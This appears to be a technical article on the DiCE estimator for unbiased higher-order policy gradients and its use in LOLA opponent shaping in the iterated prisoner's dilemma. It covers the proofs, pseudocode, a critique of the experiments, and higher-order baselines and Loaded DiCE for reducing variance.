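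If a programmer differentiates the original surrogate loss twice without rebuilding it, only $\hat f s' + f''$ remains. In the coin example, this averages −9.25 at $\theta=0.8$. At $\theta=½$ it averages −4, which is the correct value, so a test only at that point would miss the mistake. Foerster and colleagues report that the original version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 method that looks for starting parameters from which a policy can learn new tasks quickly, differentiated its policy-gradient estimates this way and so had biased gradients.

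The coin's payoff contains $\theta$ directly, but rewards in a game usually don't. When they don't, $f'$ is zero and applying the recipe twice gives the correct second derivative. Errors then begin at the third derivative, because $g$ contains $\theta$ even when $f$ does not. They begin at the second if the designer adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, a common way to encourage exploration, because the bonus depends directly on the policy's parameters. LOLA as published in 2017 needs only a second derivative and its rewards don't contain $\theta$, so the −2 error would not have affected it.

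### Why the shaper gets exactly zero

Differentiating the same surrogate loss twice does affect LOLA. The shaper's parameters appear nowhere in the opponent's surrogate loss, so the mixed derivative is zero for every trajectory. In the two-round game, where the true value is 0.125, the library returns 0 for all three possible trajectories. The estimate has zero variance, so its error is all bias and a larger batch cannot reduce it.

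The mistake is also easy to overlook. Suppose a LOLA program takes the opponent's step with an ordinary surrogate loss, plugs the new parameters into the shaper's objective, and differentiates. The program runs without errors and returns a plausible gradient, because the shaper's objective still depends on the shaper's own policy. But the gradient lacks the shaping term, so the program is actually running LookAhead, which predicts the opponent's step but ignores the shaper's influence on it.

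An obvious repair is to add the shaper's log-probabilities to the surrogate loss. This gives zero again. If $A$ contains only $\theta^1$ and $B$ contains only $\theta^2$, differentiating $A+B$ by $\theta^2$ removes $A$, and differentiating the rest by $\theta^1$ leaves nothing. The exponential of the sum behaves differently:

$$\nabla_1\nabla_2\, e^{A+B} = e^{A+B}\,(\nabla_1 A)(\nabla_2 B)^{\top}$$

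The probability of a trajectory is a product of both agents' action probabilities, so its mixed derivative with respect to the two agents' parameters is generally nonzero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each term depends on only one agent's parameters, so the mixed derivative becomes zero. DiCE exponentiates the sum of log-probabilities, which turns it back into a product and restores the mixed derivative.

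### MagicBox

The central part of DiCE is an operator called MagicBox, written $\square$. It takes a set $W$ of random draws and has two properties:

1. Its value is always 1.
2. Its gradient is $\nabla\square(W) = \square(W)\sum_{w\in W}\nabla\log p(w;\theta)$.

Multiplying a reward by MagicBox therefore leaves the reward's value unchanged, but differentiating the product introduces the scores of the actions in $W$. The derivative still contains $\square(W)$, so differentiating again introduces the scores again.

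No ordinary function is always 1 and has a nonzero gradient. MagicBox is possible because libraries have a stop-gradient operation, written $\bot$, which returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. PyTorch calls it `detach` and TensorFlow calls it `stop_gradient`. With $\ell$ for the sum of the log-probabilities of the draws in $W$,

$$\square(W) = \exp\big(\ell - \bot(\ell)\big)$$

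The exponent is a number minus itself, so the value is $e^0=1$. The library treats $\bot(\ell)$ as a constant when differentiating, so the chain rule gives $\square(W)\,\nabla\ell$, as the second property requires. Foerster and colleagues note that Josh Dillon had used the same trick in an earlier TensorFlow library.

An equivalent form is $p/\bot(p)$, where $p$ is the product of the probabilities. TensorFlow Probability's documentation derives its estimator in this form. The exponential form is numerically safer in long games. Over 150 rounds, two agents take 300 actions, and if each action has probability ½, $p$ is about $10^{-90}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero, so the program would divide zero by zero. The exponential form instead uses the sum of the logarithms, which is only about −208.

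Schulman and colleagues had already listed a surrogate loss with such ratios in 2015, but it added up a separate ratio for each action. Each ratio contains only one agent's parameters, so the mixed derivative is still zero. DiCE instead multiplies together the ratios for all the actions that influence a reward.

### The objective for two agents

DiCE multiplies each reward by the MagicBox of every action that could have influenced it. In a two-agent game, these are both agents' actions up to that round. Agent $i$'s objective for one trajectory is

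$$\mathcal L^i_\square = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square_t\,r^i_t, \qquad \square_t = \exp\big(\ell_t-\bot(\ell_t)\big)$$

$$\ell_t = \sum_{l=0}^{t}\Big(\log\pi^1(a^1_l\mid s_l) + \log\pi^2(a^2_l\mid s_l)\Big)$$

Every $\square_t$ evaluates to 1, so the objective equals the discounted return. The value of a surrogate loss is a return multiplied by log-probabilities, which has no useful meaning. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) counts this as an advantage of DiCE, along with its correct higher derivatives, and notes that DiCE's first derivative is the same as REINFORCE's.

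DiCE sums over rewards and groups each one with the actions that influenced it, whereas the surrogate loss sums over actions and groups each one with the rewards it influences. For first derivatives, the two differ only in the order of summation. For higher derivatives, DiCE's grouping is simpler because the set of actions that influenced a reward stays the same after each differentiation. It also automatically leaves out the scores of actions that didn't influence the reward. Multiplying the whole return by a single MagicBox of all the actions would also be unbiased, but in the two-round game the mixed-derivative estimate would have 11 times the variance.

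### The proof

Foerster and colleagues prove by induction that the derivatives are unbiased at every order. Take a single reward $r$, and let $\ell$ and $\square$ refer to the actions that influence it. To keep the notation light, suppose there is only one parameter. Define a sequence of quantities by

$$c_0 = r, \qquad c_{n+1} = \nabla c_n + c_n\nabla\ell$$

These have the right averages. For any quantity $c$ that may contain $\theta$,

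$$\nabla\sum_\tau p\,c = \sum_\tau p\,\big(\nabla c + c\,\nabla\log p\big)$$

and $\nabla\log p$ equals $\nabla\ell$, since the environment's own probabilities don't contain $\theta$. So the average of $c_{n+1}$ is the derivative of the average of $c_n$. Starting from $c_0=r$, the average of $c_n$ is therefore the $n$th derivative of the expected reward.

It remains to show that differentiating $\square r$ exactly $n$ times gives $\square c_n$. For $n=0$ this is true by definition. If it is true for some $n$, one more derivative gives

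$$\nabla(\square c_n) = \square\,\nabla c_n + c_n\,\square\,\nabla\ell = \square\,\big(\nabla c_n + c_n\nabla\ell\big) = \square\,c_{n+1}$$

so it is true for $n+1$ as well. Once the library has finished differentiating, it evaluates $\square$ as 1, and the result is $c_n$. Adding up the discounted rewards completes the proof.

Differentiation must come before replacing $\square$ with 1, because otherwise every derivative of $\square$ would be zero. Foerster and colleagues wrote "evaluates to" as an arrow without giving formal rules for it, and van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije (2021) point out in *Storchastic* that this notation doesn't forbid replacing $\square$ too early. They define evaluation precisely enough to rule this out, and prove the same recursion again. They also state that the rewards and probabilities must not contain stop-gradients of their own, a condition programmers could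 easily break. If someone has applied a stop-gradient to part of a reward that depends on $\theta$, DiCE cannot restore the missing dependence.

The ratio form offers a shorter route to the same result. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that produced the trajectories. For any nearby $\theta$,

$$V(\theta) = \sum_\tau p(\tau;\theta_0)\,\frac{p(\tau;\theta)}{p(\tau;\theta_0)}\,r(\tau)$$

as long as every trajectory that is possible under $\theta$ is also possible under $\theta_0$. This is the standard formula for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Because the two sides are equal for all nearby $\theta$, all their derivatives at $\theta_0$ are equal too. At $\theta_0$ the ratio is 1, and the ratio is exactly what MagicBox computes, with the stop-gradient holding the denominator at $\theta_0$.

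The proof covers derivatives of the expected return, but not everything calculated from them, such as a product of two estimates from the same trajectories. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) accepts that differentiating a surrogate loss twice gives a biased estimate of the second derivative, but disputes that meta-learning needs an unbiased one.

### The code and the Hessian-vector product

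The objective and LOLA's shaping term fit in eight lines of pseudocode:

```
def magic_box(x):
    return exp(x - stop_gradient(x))

def dice(logp1, logp2, r):           # one row per episode, one column per round
    past = cumulative_sum(logp1 + logp2, along=rounds)
    return mean(sum(gamma**t * magic_box(past) * r, along=rounds))

v  = grad(dice(logp1, logp2, r1), theta2)
g2 = grad(dice(logp1, logp2, r2), theta2, create_graph=True)
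shaping = grad(dot(stop_gradient(v), g2), theta1)
```

For each reward, the cumulative sum adds up the log-probabilities of all actions up to that round. *ipd_DiCE_om.py*, a public PyTorch script for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, builds its objective in the same way and adds a baseline. PyTorch can differentiate the gradient again only if it has recorded the operations that produced it, which requires the option `create_graph=True`. This option is off by default.

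The last line is a *Hessian-vector product*. (A Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives.) Like LOLA-PG, the program never builds the mixed matrix. It takes the dot product of `v` and `g2` and differentiates that single number by $\theta^1$:

$$\nabla_1\big(v^{\top}\,\nabla_2\mathcal L^2_\square\big) = \big(\nabla_1\nabla_2\mathcal L^2_\square\big)\,v$$

Computing this product takes one extra backward pass through the record, whereas the full matrix would take one for each entry of `g2`. According to Schulman and colleagues, such a product usually takes not much more computation than the gradient itself.

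The equation holds only if $v$ is constant, so the pseudocode puts a stop-gradient around it. If the program recorded how `v` was computed and had no stop-gradient, the product rule would add the term with $\nabla_1\nabla_2V^1$, which the 2017 LOLA paper drops. The pseudocode also uses one batch of trajectories for both `v` and `g2`, so their product has the same bias as in LOLA-PG.

### The same estimate as LOLA-PG

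Differentiating the two-agent objective by hand shows how DiCE relates to the 2017 formula. Let $A_t$ be the sum of the shaper's log-probabilities up to round $t$ and $B_t$ the sum of the opponent's, so that $\ell_t = A_t + B_t$. The derivative of the opponent's objective by the opponent's parameters is

$$\nabla_2\mathcal L^2_\square = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^2_t\;\square_t\,\nabla_2B_t$$

An ordinary surrogate loss gives the same numbers at this point, but without the $\square_t$. That factor still contains the shaper's log-probabilities, and differentiating by $\theta^1$ brings them out:

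$$\nabla_1\nabla_2\mathcal L^2_\square = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^2_t\;\square_t\,(\nabla_1A_t)(\nabla_2B_t)^{\top}$$

Setting $\square_t$ to 1 and writing $A_t$ and $B_t$ as sums gives the expression that Foerster and colleagues averaged over trajectories in the LOLA paper. In it, each of the opponent's rewards is multiplied by the shaper's score sum up to that round and by the opponent's score sum up to the same round.

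The two expressions are equal for every trajectory, not only on average. Given the same batch, DiCE without a baseline and LOLA-PG return the same matrix, apart from rounding. They therefore have the same variance and need the same number of trajectories in the two-round game.

If LOLA-DiCE learns from smaller batches than the original LOLA, a better formula for the mixed derivative cannot be the reason. The cause would have to be another difference between the two methods, such as the baseline or the number of opponent steps the shaper looks ahead.

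### What automation makes possible

DiCE removes the need to derive a new formula for each new problem. If the agents share part of a network, for example, the mixed derivative has an extra term that LOLA-PG omits. With DiCE, automatic differentiation computes that term. It also computes the second derivative of the shaper's log-probabilities, which would otherwise have to be programmed by hand for a shaper that expects its opponent to use LOLA.

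Looking several steps ahead benefits most. Suppose the opponent takes two learning steps, from $\theta^2$ to $\theta^{2\prime}$ and then to $\theta^{2\prime\prime}$. Write $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the derivatives of $\theta^{2\prime}$ and $\theta^{2\prime\prime}$ with respect to the shaper's parameters. The chain rule gives

$$D_1 = \eta\,\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

$$D_2 = D_1 + \eta\,\Big(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1,\theta^{2\prime}) + D_1\,\nabla_2\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1,\theta^{2\prime})\Big)$$

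The shaper influences the opponent's second step both directly and by changing the parameters from which that step starts. The indirect effect depends on $\nabla_2\nabla_2V^2$, the second derivatives of the opponent's value with respect to its own parameters. LOLA-PG has no formula for these derivatives, and its Taylor expansion covers only one step. A DiCE program repeats the opponent's update in a loop, with new trajectories each time, and differentiates the final result. Zhao and colleagues describe direct differentiation through the opponent's update as the conceptual basis of LOLA-DiCE.

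The same mixed derivative is useful outside opponent shaping. *Neural Auto-Curricula* (2021) needs it to differentiate through the training of a best-response policy, and uses DiCE because it works with ordinary automatic differentiation. Van Krieken and colleagues built Storchastic, a PyTorch library that extends DiCE to other gradient estimators and lets programmers choose a different one for each sampling step. They wanted this flexibility partly because DiCE uses the score function in its plainest form, which gives it high variance.

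In *Loaded DiCE* (2019), three of DiCE's designers, Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, similarly call the variance of the original objective unacceptable for first derivatives as well as higher ones. They say it has limited the use of methods that depend on those derivatives.

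## LOLA-DiCE in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA-DiCE, a version of LOLA, in the DiCE paper. Although the original DiCE objective has high variance, they used it to train agents that cooperated with batches of only 64 episodes, too few for the original LOLA to learn stably. Both methods estimate the mixed second derivative in the same way, so the difference must come from something else.

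### The algorithm

LOLA-DiCE computes one update for the shaper as follows:

1. Copy the opponent's parameters: $\theta^{2\prime} \leftarrow \theta^2$.
2. Play a batch of episodes between $\theta^1$ and $\theta^{2\prime}$.
3. Compute the opponent's DiCE objective on this batch and take a simulated learning step, $\theta^{2\prime} \leftarrow \theta^{2\prime} + \eta\,\nabla_2\mathcal L^2_\square$, keeping the record of how the new parameters depend on $\theta^1$.
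4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with new episodes each time, until the opponent has taken $K$ steps.
5. Play one more batch between $\theta^1$ and the final $\theta^{2\prime}$.
6. Compute the shaper's DiCE objective on this last batch, differentiate it by $\theta^1$, including through the $K$ recorded steps, and update $\theta^1$.

The simulated steps are called *inner steps* or *look-ahead steps*, and the shaper's own update is the *outer step*. After the outer step, the program discards $\theta^{2\prime}$. The real opponent's parameters change only through its own update. If the opponent also uses LOLA-DiCE, it runs the same procedure with the roles reversed.

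The record in step 3 makes shaping possible. A standard optimiser overwrites the old parameters without recording how the new ones depend on $\theta^1$. The public script *ipd_DiCE_om.py* instead computes the inner step with ordinary arithmetic, which PyTorch can differentiate.

With one inner step, the derivative in step 6 is, for each episode,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^1_t\,\big(\nabla_1A_t + D_1\,\nabla_2B_t\big), \qquad D_1 = \eta\,\nabla_1\nabla_2\mathcal L^2_\square$$

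where $\nabla_1A_t$ and $\nabla_2B_t$ are again the two agents' score sums up to round $t$. The rewards and score sums come from the last batch, and $D_1$ comes from the inner batch. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient against the updated opponent, and the second is the shaping term. The shaper's own objective needs only one differentiation here, so DiCE's correct second derivatives matter only in the opponent's step. But the shaper's objective must include the opponent's log-probabilities, which an ordinary policy-gradient loss would leave out.

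*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the same split into a direct term and a shaping term for any opponent whose internal state changes by a differentiable rule. In LOLA, that state is the opponent's parameters. The 2026 method instead uses the opponent's beliefs, which are fewer and follow a known formula.

### What the shaper must know

Like the original LOLA, LOLA-DiCE requires the opponent's parameters, rewards, step size and learning rule. The original could take its estimates from episodes the agents had actually played, but LOLA-DiCE's last batch requires episodes against an opponent that has taken a learning step the real opponent has not. The shaper has to play these episodes in a simulator, choosing the actions for both sides.

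Zhao and colleagues assume that the environment's rules are fully known, though they note that a learned model could in principle replace them. This assumption is easy to meet in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rules are a payoff table, but it is much stronger for an agent that learns by acting in the world.

Each inner step also requires a new batch and more memory for the record. Zhao and colleagues found that this memory use forces a choice between more inner steps and larger batches.

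### The likeness to model-agnostic meta-learning

Foerster and colleagues point out that LOLA-DiCE works much like the meta-learning method MAML. Both simulate some learning, measure the return afterwards, and differentiate that return through the simulated learning. Metz and colleagues had already applied the same idea to generative adversarial networks, differentiating through several of the opposing network's updates. Foerster and colleagues noted in the LOLA paper that this earlier method requires an end-to-end differentiable loss, which sampled play does not provide.

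Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat MAML and LOLA as cases of one problem. An outer learner chooses parameters $\phi$ to maximise a return that depends on $\phi$ and on an inner learner's parameters after $K$ gradient steps. In MAML, $\phi$ is the inner learner's starting point, and both learners maximise the same return. In LOLA, $\phi$ is the shaper's policy, the inner learner is the opponent, and the two learners maximise different returns.

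The derivative of the inner learner's new parameters with respect to $\phi$, after one step of size $\eta$, shows an important difference:

$$\text{MAML: } I + \eta\,\nabla^2V \qquad\qquad \text{LOLA: } \eta\,\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2$$

The identity matrix $I$ appears in MAML because moving the starting point also moves the end point. $I$ still provides a usable gradient when a program omits the second derivative or computes it incorrectly, which may be why the original version of MAML could work with an incorrect second derivative. LOLA has no such term, so it cannot do any shaping without the second derivative.

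LOLA's reliance on the second derivative also limits what it can borrow from research on meta-learning. *No DICE* disputes the need for an unbiased second derivative in meta-gradient estimation. It concludes that DiCE-like estimators always add bias to meta-gradients and can add variance. It therefore advises against using them in meta-learning, but an opponent shaper cannot follow that advice by omitting the second derivative.

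### Checks against exact derivatives

Before training any agents, Foerster and colleagues checked DiCE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the exact derivatives are available. They fixed the policies, estimated the gradient and the Hessian from 100,000 samples, and compared every entry with its true value. The correlation was 0.999 for the gradient and 0.97 for the Hessian.

These correlations support the proof, but they are a weaker test than they appear. Correlation ignores scale, so an estimator that doubled every derivative would still score 1. The Hessian's correlation also pools all its entries, so it doesn't show how accurate the mixed derivatives are on their own.

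The sample size was also far larger than any batch in the learning experiments. If the errors are random noise, independent of the true values, a correlation of 0.97 means that the variance of the noise is about 6% of the variance of the true entries. For 0.999 it is about 0.2%, some 30 times less. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, which allows a rough extrapolation to smaller batches:

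| Samples | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (measured) | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 (extrapolated) | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 64 (extrapolated) | about 0.5 | 0.10 |

The extrapolation assumes that each sample is one episode, and other policies or a better baseline would change the numbers. Still, it suggests that a Hessian estimated from 64 episodes is almost entirely noise. An agent could learn from such estimates only if the errors averaged out over many updates.

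Foerster and colleagues also measured how the gradient's accuracy depends on the baseline. With 128 samples, the correlation rose as the value function that supplied the baseline became more accurate during training. Estimates are therefore least accurate early in training, before the value function has learned much. The researchers then varied the sample size, with a fully trained baseline and with none, and concluded that the baseline is essential for accurate gradients. They made this comparison only for the gradient and plotted a single curve for the Hessian, so it doesn't show that the baseline helps with second derivatives.

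### The learning experiment

Foerster and colleagues then trained pairs of naive learners, pairs of original LOLA agents, and pairs of LOLA-DiCE agents with different numbers of look-ahead steps. Each episode lasted 150 rounds, and each batch had 64 episodes. The inner step size was 1 and the learning rate was 0.3. They ran each method five times and plotted the two agents' average reward per round.

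The LOLA-DiCE agents reached high joint rewards, while the original LOLA showed no stable learning. Foerster and colleagues attribute its failure to the smaller batch size, since the original experiments used batches of 4,000.

Five runs are too few to rule out frequent failure, since a method that failed 45% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in 20. High joint rewards also don't show how the agents cooperate. Two tit-for-tat players and two unconditional cooperators both average −1 per round, but only the tit-for-tat players would retaliate against a defector.

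In the comparison, LOLA-DiCE also uses more data than the original LOLA, which had only 64 episodes. LOLA-DiCE plays $K+1$ batches per update, so it uses 128 episodes with one inner step and 256 with three, still far fewer than 4,000.

### Why LOLA-DiCE might need fewer episodes

The two methods differ in several ways at once:

| | Original LOLA | LOLA-DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's effect on the shaper, $\nabla_2V^1$ | Measured before the opponent's step | Measured after it, on new episodes |
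| Term that the 2017 rule dropped | Missing | Included |
| Look-ahead steps | One | Any number |
| Baseline for the mixed derivative | None | Little or none |
| Shaper's optimiser | Plain gradient ascent | Adam |

The 2018 experiment varies only one factor separately, the number of look-ahead steps, but an agent that looks further ahead also simulates more learning in total and plays more episodes. LOLA-DiCE with one inner step is the closest comparison with the original LOLA, but the two still differ in every other factor in the table.

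LOLA-DiCE samples new episodes for the last batch, which removes the correlated errors that can bias the original LOLA's shaping term. In the two-round game described earlier, that bias is only about 6% of the true value at 64 episodes, which is too small to prevent learning, though it could be larger over 150 rounds. Fresh sampling also adds a source of noise, because LOLA-DiCE evaluates the shaper's return at the opponent's *estimated* new parameters, while the original update uses only the derivative of the opponent's estimated step.

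LOLA-DiCE avoids the Taylor expansion, which is accurate only for small steps. An inner step size of 1 is not small in this game. Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time in every state, with logistic parameters and a discount factor of 0.96. The opponent's exact gradient is about −1.5 for each of the four states after the opening, so one step of size 1 cuts its probability of cooperating in those states from 50% to 18%.

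The original LOLA estimates the effect of changing the opponent's policy from the policy it had before this step. There, raising the opponent's parameter for the state after mutual cooperation appears to increase the shaper's return at a rate of 3.0 per unit. After the step, the rate is only 0.69, mainly because mutual cooperation has become rare. At these settings, the two methods would therefore follow quite different gradients even with unlimited data. This doesn't prove that the expansion caused the failure, since a stronger push towards reciprocity might help.

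Direct differentiation does work with steps this large when the derivatives are exact. In *Proximal Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness (POLA)*, Zhao and colleagues found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs with one-round memory and a separate parameter for each state. The commands for these runs, which Silent-Zebra published with the code, set the inner step size to 3 and the outer one to 25. Rewards in that version of the game are a third of their usual size, so the inner step is equivalent to the step of 1 used in the usual game in 2018.

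**The baseline** is unlikely to explain much. The DiCE paper subtracts a baseline by adding a term $(1-\square(\{w\}))\,b_w$ for each action $w$. A single action depends on only one agent's parameters, so differentiating this term with respect to both agents' parameters gives zero. The baseline therefore reduces noise in first derivatives but leaves the mixed derivative unchanged, as in the original LOLA. *ipd_DiCE_om.py* treats both agents' actions in a round as one unit, which adds a correction to the mixed derivative, but only for pairs of scores from the same round. Farquhar and colleagues list the lack of a proper baseline for higher derivatives as one of DiCE's two main drawbacks.

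The step sizes and the optimiser could matter a great deal. The policies' step size was 0.005 in 2017 and 0.3 in 2018, a 60-fold increase. The DiCE paper gives no separate value for the original LOLA. If that method also ran at 0.3 with plain gradient ascent, the random error in each update would have been about 470 times larger than in 2017, because the steps were 60 times larger and the batches 62.5 times smaller. Larger steps cover the same distance in fewer updates, but the accumulated error would still have been about 60 times larger. A smaller step size might then have stabilised the original LOLA without a larger batch, though learning would have been slower.

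According to Zhao and colleagues, LOLA-DiCE uses the Adam optimiser for its outer step. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so large, noisy gradients don't produce equally large steps. The original LOLA experiments used plain gradient steps. Foerster and colleagues released the two methods as separate scripts. If the 2018 comparison also used plain gradient steps for the original LOLA, Adam alone could account for some of the difference in stability.

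The experiment therefore shows that LOLA-DiCE can learn from small batches at settings where the original LOLA fails, but not which component is responsible. A better test would give both methods the same optimiser and total number of episodes, tune their step sizes separately, and then change one component at a time.

### Later runs

Later experiments mostly vary LOLA-DiCE rather than return to the original method. The script *ipd_DiCE_om.py* compares zero to three look-ahead steps, with batches of 128, an inner step size of 0.3 and Adam with a learning rate of 0.2. According to a copy of the project's notes on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, two steps appear to be the most stable choice when agents have to estimate each other's parameters. The script uses one fixed random seed for each setting, so this is only weak evidence that two steps are better than one or three.

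Zhao and colleagues also tried two inner steps in a harder version of the game, in which recurrent networks read the whole history of play. Two steps did not make LOLA-DiCE learn reciprocity more consistently than one, even with batches of 2,000.

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct challenge to the 2018 result. They ran LOLA-DiCE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 10 random seeds, and it failed when they estimated the opponent's step from 128 episodes but succeeded with 1,024. Foerster and colleagues succeeded with 64, perhaps because they used other settings or were lucky in their five runs. Still, LOLA-DiCE evidently can need large batches, even in a game with five parameters per agent.

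## Reducing the variance of second-order estimates

LOLA-DiCE needs so many episodes mainly because its score sums get noisier as episodes get longer. Suppose a player cooperates with probability ½ in every round, and a single logistic parameter sets that probability. Each action's score is then +½ or −½, with a variance of ¼. The actions are independent, so their variances add, and over 150 rounds the summed score has a variance of 37.5 and a standard deviation of about 6.1.

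The mixed derivative multiplies each of the opponent's rewards by two of these sums, one for each agent. The sums are independent and have mean zero, so their product has variance 37.5 × 37.5 and standard deviation 37.5. In a 10-round game, the standard deviation would be 2.5. It grows in proportion to the episode's length, whereas the standard deviation of one agent's score sum grows only with the square root of the length.

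The estimator then adds up such products for every round. Neighbouring rounds share nearly all their scores, so their errors mostly have the same sign and don't cancel. Discounting eventually stops the total error from growing with the number of rounds, but by then it is large. For two players who choose by coin flip in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 150 rounds and a discount factor of 0.96, a single episode's estimate of the mixed derivative has a standard deviation of about 167. The true value is zero, since neither player responds to the other. Averaging over 64 episodes still leaves a typical error of 21.

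Nearly all of this noise arises because the estimator multiplies a constant, the opponent's average loss of 1.5 points per round, by random score sums. Baselines are meant to subtract such constants, but DiCE's original baseline doesn't do this for the terms that a shaper needs.

### Why the original baseline misses the mixed derivative

Foerster and colleagues gave DiCE a baseline that adds the term $(1-\square(\{w\}))\,b_w$ for each action $w$, where $b_w$ is the baseline's value. Differentiating this twice by the same parameter gives

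$$-b_w\big((\nabla\log\pi_w)^2 + \nabla^2\log\pi_w\big)$$

which pairs the action's score only with itself. But the second derivative of the return also contains products of scores from *different* actions. In a long episode these are the great majority, and the baseline leaves them as they were.

A shaper gets nothing from it, because no single action depends on both agents' parameters.

Treating each round's two actions as one node reduces the variance very little. For the last reward of a 150-round game, the baseline then applies to only 150 of the 22,500 pairs of scores. In the coin-flip example, it lowers the standard deviation from 167 to 164.

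### A baseline for higher orders

Mao, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Any Order Gradient Estimation in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, repaired this with one extra factor. Their baseline term is

$$\sum_w \square(\{w' : w' \text{ influences } w\})\,\big(1-\square(\{w\})\big)\,b_w$$

The second factor evaluates to zero, so the term doesn't change the objective's value. A first derivative can be nonzero only if it acts on that factor, so the first-order estimate is the same as with the original baseline. With two derivatives, one can act on the new factor and produce the score of an earlier action, while the other produces the score of the later action $w$. The estimator therefore subtracts $w$'s baseline from the return that multiplies each such pair of scores. This doesn't bias the estimate, because $w$'s score averages to zero whatever happened before it.

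The new term reuses the program's existing baseline function, such as a learned estimate of each state's value. Mao and colleagues report that it "dramatically" reduces the variance of second-order estimates, and that in their experiments it also reduced the variance of third- and fourth-order ones. They also tried it in LOLA-DiCE.

Van Krieken and colleagues found that the formula leaves some terms without a baseline. If two random draws depend on the parameters but not on each other, as with simultaneous moves in a game, neither appears in the other's extra factor, but the product of their scores still appears in the second derivative. To cover these terms, one can put all the draws in some order and include every earlier draw in each extra factor, whether or not it influences the current one. They proved that this version covers every term at any order, whereas the 2019 proof went only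 up to the second order.

### Loaded DiCE

Even with a baseline, the estimator still uses sampled returns, which include the randomness of every later round. For first derivatives, a better option is the *advantage*, the difference between an action's expected return and the policy's average return in the same state. Farquhar and colleagues rewrote DiCE to accept advantages.

Let $R_t$ be the discounted return from round $t$ onwards, so that $r_t = R_t - \gamma R_{t+1}$, and let $\square_t$ again be the MagicBox of all actions up to round $t$. Substituting into the DiCE objective gives

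$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square_t\,r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square_t\,R_t - \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t+1}\,\square_t\,R_{t+1}$$

Shifting the index of the last sum by one turns its terms into $\gamma^t\,\square_{t-1}R_t$. The MagicBox of no actions is 1 and there is no return after the final round, so the two sums combine into

$$R_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,(\square_t-\square_{t-1})\,R_t$$

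So far this is the same objective with the same derivatives for every trajectory. But it now pairs the actions of round $t$ with everything that follows them. Once the state and the actions in round $t$ are fixed, the earlier history has no further effect on the future, so the average return $Q(s_t,a_t)$ can take the place of the sampled $R_t$. Subtracting the state's value $V(s_t)$ as a baseline leaves the advantage, and dropping $R_0$, which has no derivatives, gives

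$$\mathcal L = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,(\square_t-\square_{t-1})\,\mathrm{Adv}_t$$

In a two-player game, the state must include whatever either player remembers, and $a_t$ stands for both players' actions. The shaper must also predict the opponent's returns, because the opponent's advantages appear in the mixed derivative.

To write that derivative out, let $g_t$ and $h_t$ be the shaper's and the opponent's scores in round $t$, and let $G_t$ and $H_t$ be their sums up to that round. Differentiating the opponent's objective once by each agent's parameters gives

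$$\nabla_1\nabla_2\mathcal L^2 = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{Adv}^2_t\,\big(G_tH_t^{\top}-G_{t-1}H_{t-1}^{\top}\big)$$

$$= \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{Adv}^2_t\,\big(g_th_t^{\top}+g_tH_{t-1}^{\top}+G_{t-1}h_t^{\top}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Adv}^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage, not a square. Each pair of actions is now multiplied by the advantage at the time of the later one. The product $g_tH_{t-1}^{\top}$ is the important one for reciprocity, because it links the shaper's current action to what the opponent did earlier. If the shaper cooperates after the opponent has cooperated, and the opponent gains from this, the product records that the opponent's earlier cooperation paid off.

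In the two-round game, only this product contributes. If the opponent cooperates first, its second-round payoff is 0 or −2, with an average of −1, so its advantage is +1 when the shaper cooperates and −1 when the shaper defects. The product of the scores is +¼ in the first case and −¼ in the second, so multiplying by the advantage gives an estimate of +¼ in both. If the opponent defects first, the estimate is 0.

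The average is ½ × ¼ = 0.125, the correct value. The variance is 0.03125 − 0.015625 = 0.015625, a third of what it was with trimmed score sums alone, so a standard error of 0.0625 takes 4 trajectories instead of 12. The remaining noise comes only from whether the opponent opens with cooperation, and no advantage can remove it.

The gains are much larger in long games. These are the calculated standard deviations for the two coin-flippers, assuming that each method knows the true values:

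| Estimator of the mixed derivative | Standard deviation, one episode |
|---|---|
| DiCE, with or without a baseline on each agent's action | 167 |
| DiCE, with a baseline on each round's pair of actions | 164 |
| Baseline of Mao and colleagues, each action its own node | 45 |
| Baseline of van Krieken and colleagues | 30 |
| Loaded DiCE | 25 |

Going from 167 to 25 means that the same accuracy takes about 44 times fewer episodes. The higher-order baseline accounts for most of this reduction, and advantages add a little more. The gap that van Krieken and colleagues found has a surprisingly large effect here, since leaving the simultaneous moves without a baseline more than doubles the variance.

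No program knows the true values in practice. An error in $V$ only adds noise when $V$ serves as a baseline for sampled returns, but an error in a learned $Q$ biases the derivative. Farquhar and colleagues control this trade-off with a standard formula, generalised advantage estimation:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\tau)^k\,\big(r_{t+k}+\gamma \hat V(s_{t+k+1})-\hat V(s_{t+k})\big)$$

At $\tau=1$, all the value estimates cancel except the baseline $\hat V(s_t)$, so the advantage uses sampled rewards to estimate the return. At $\tau=0$, it uses one sampled reward and estimates the remaining return with $\hat V$.

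### Tests on random problems

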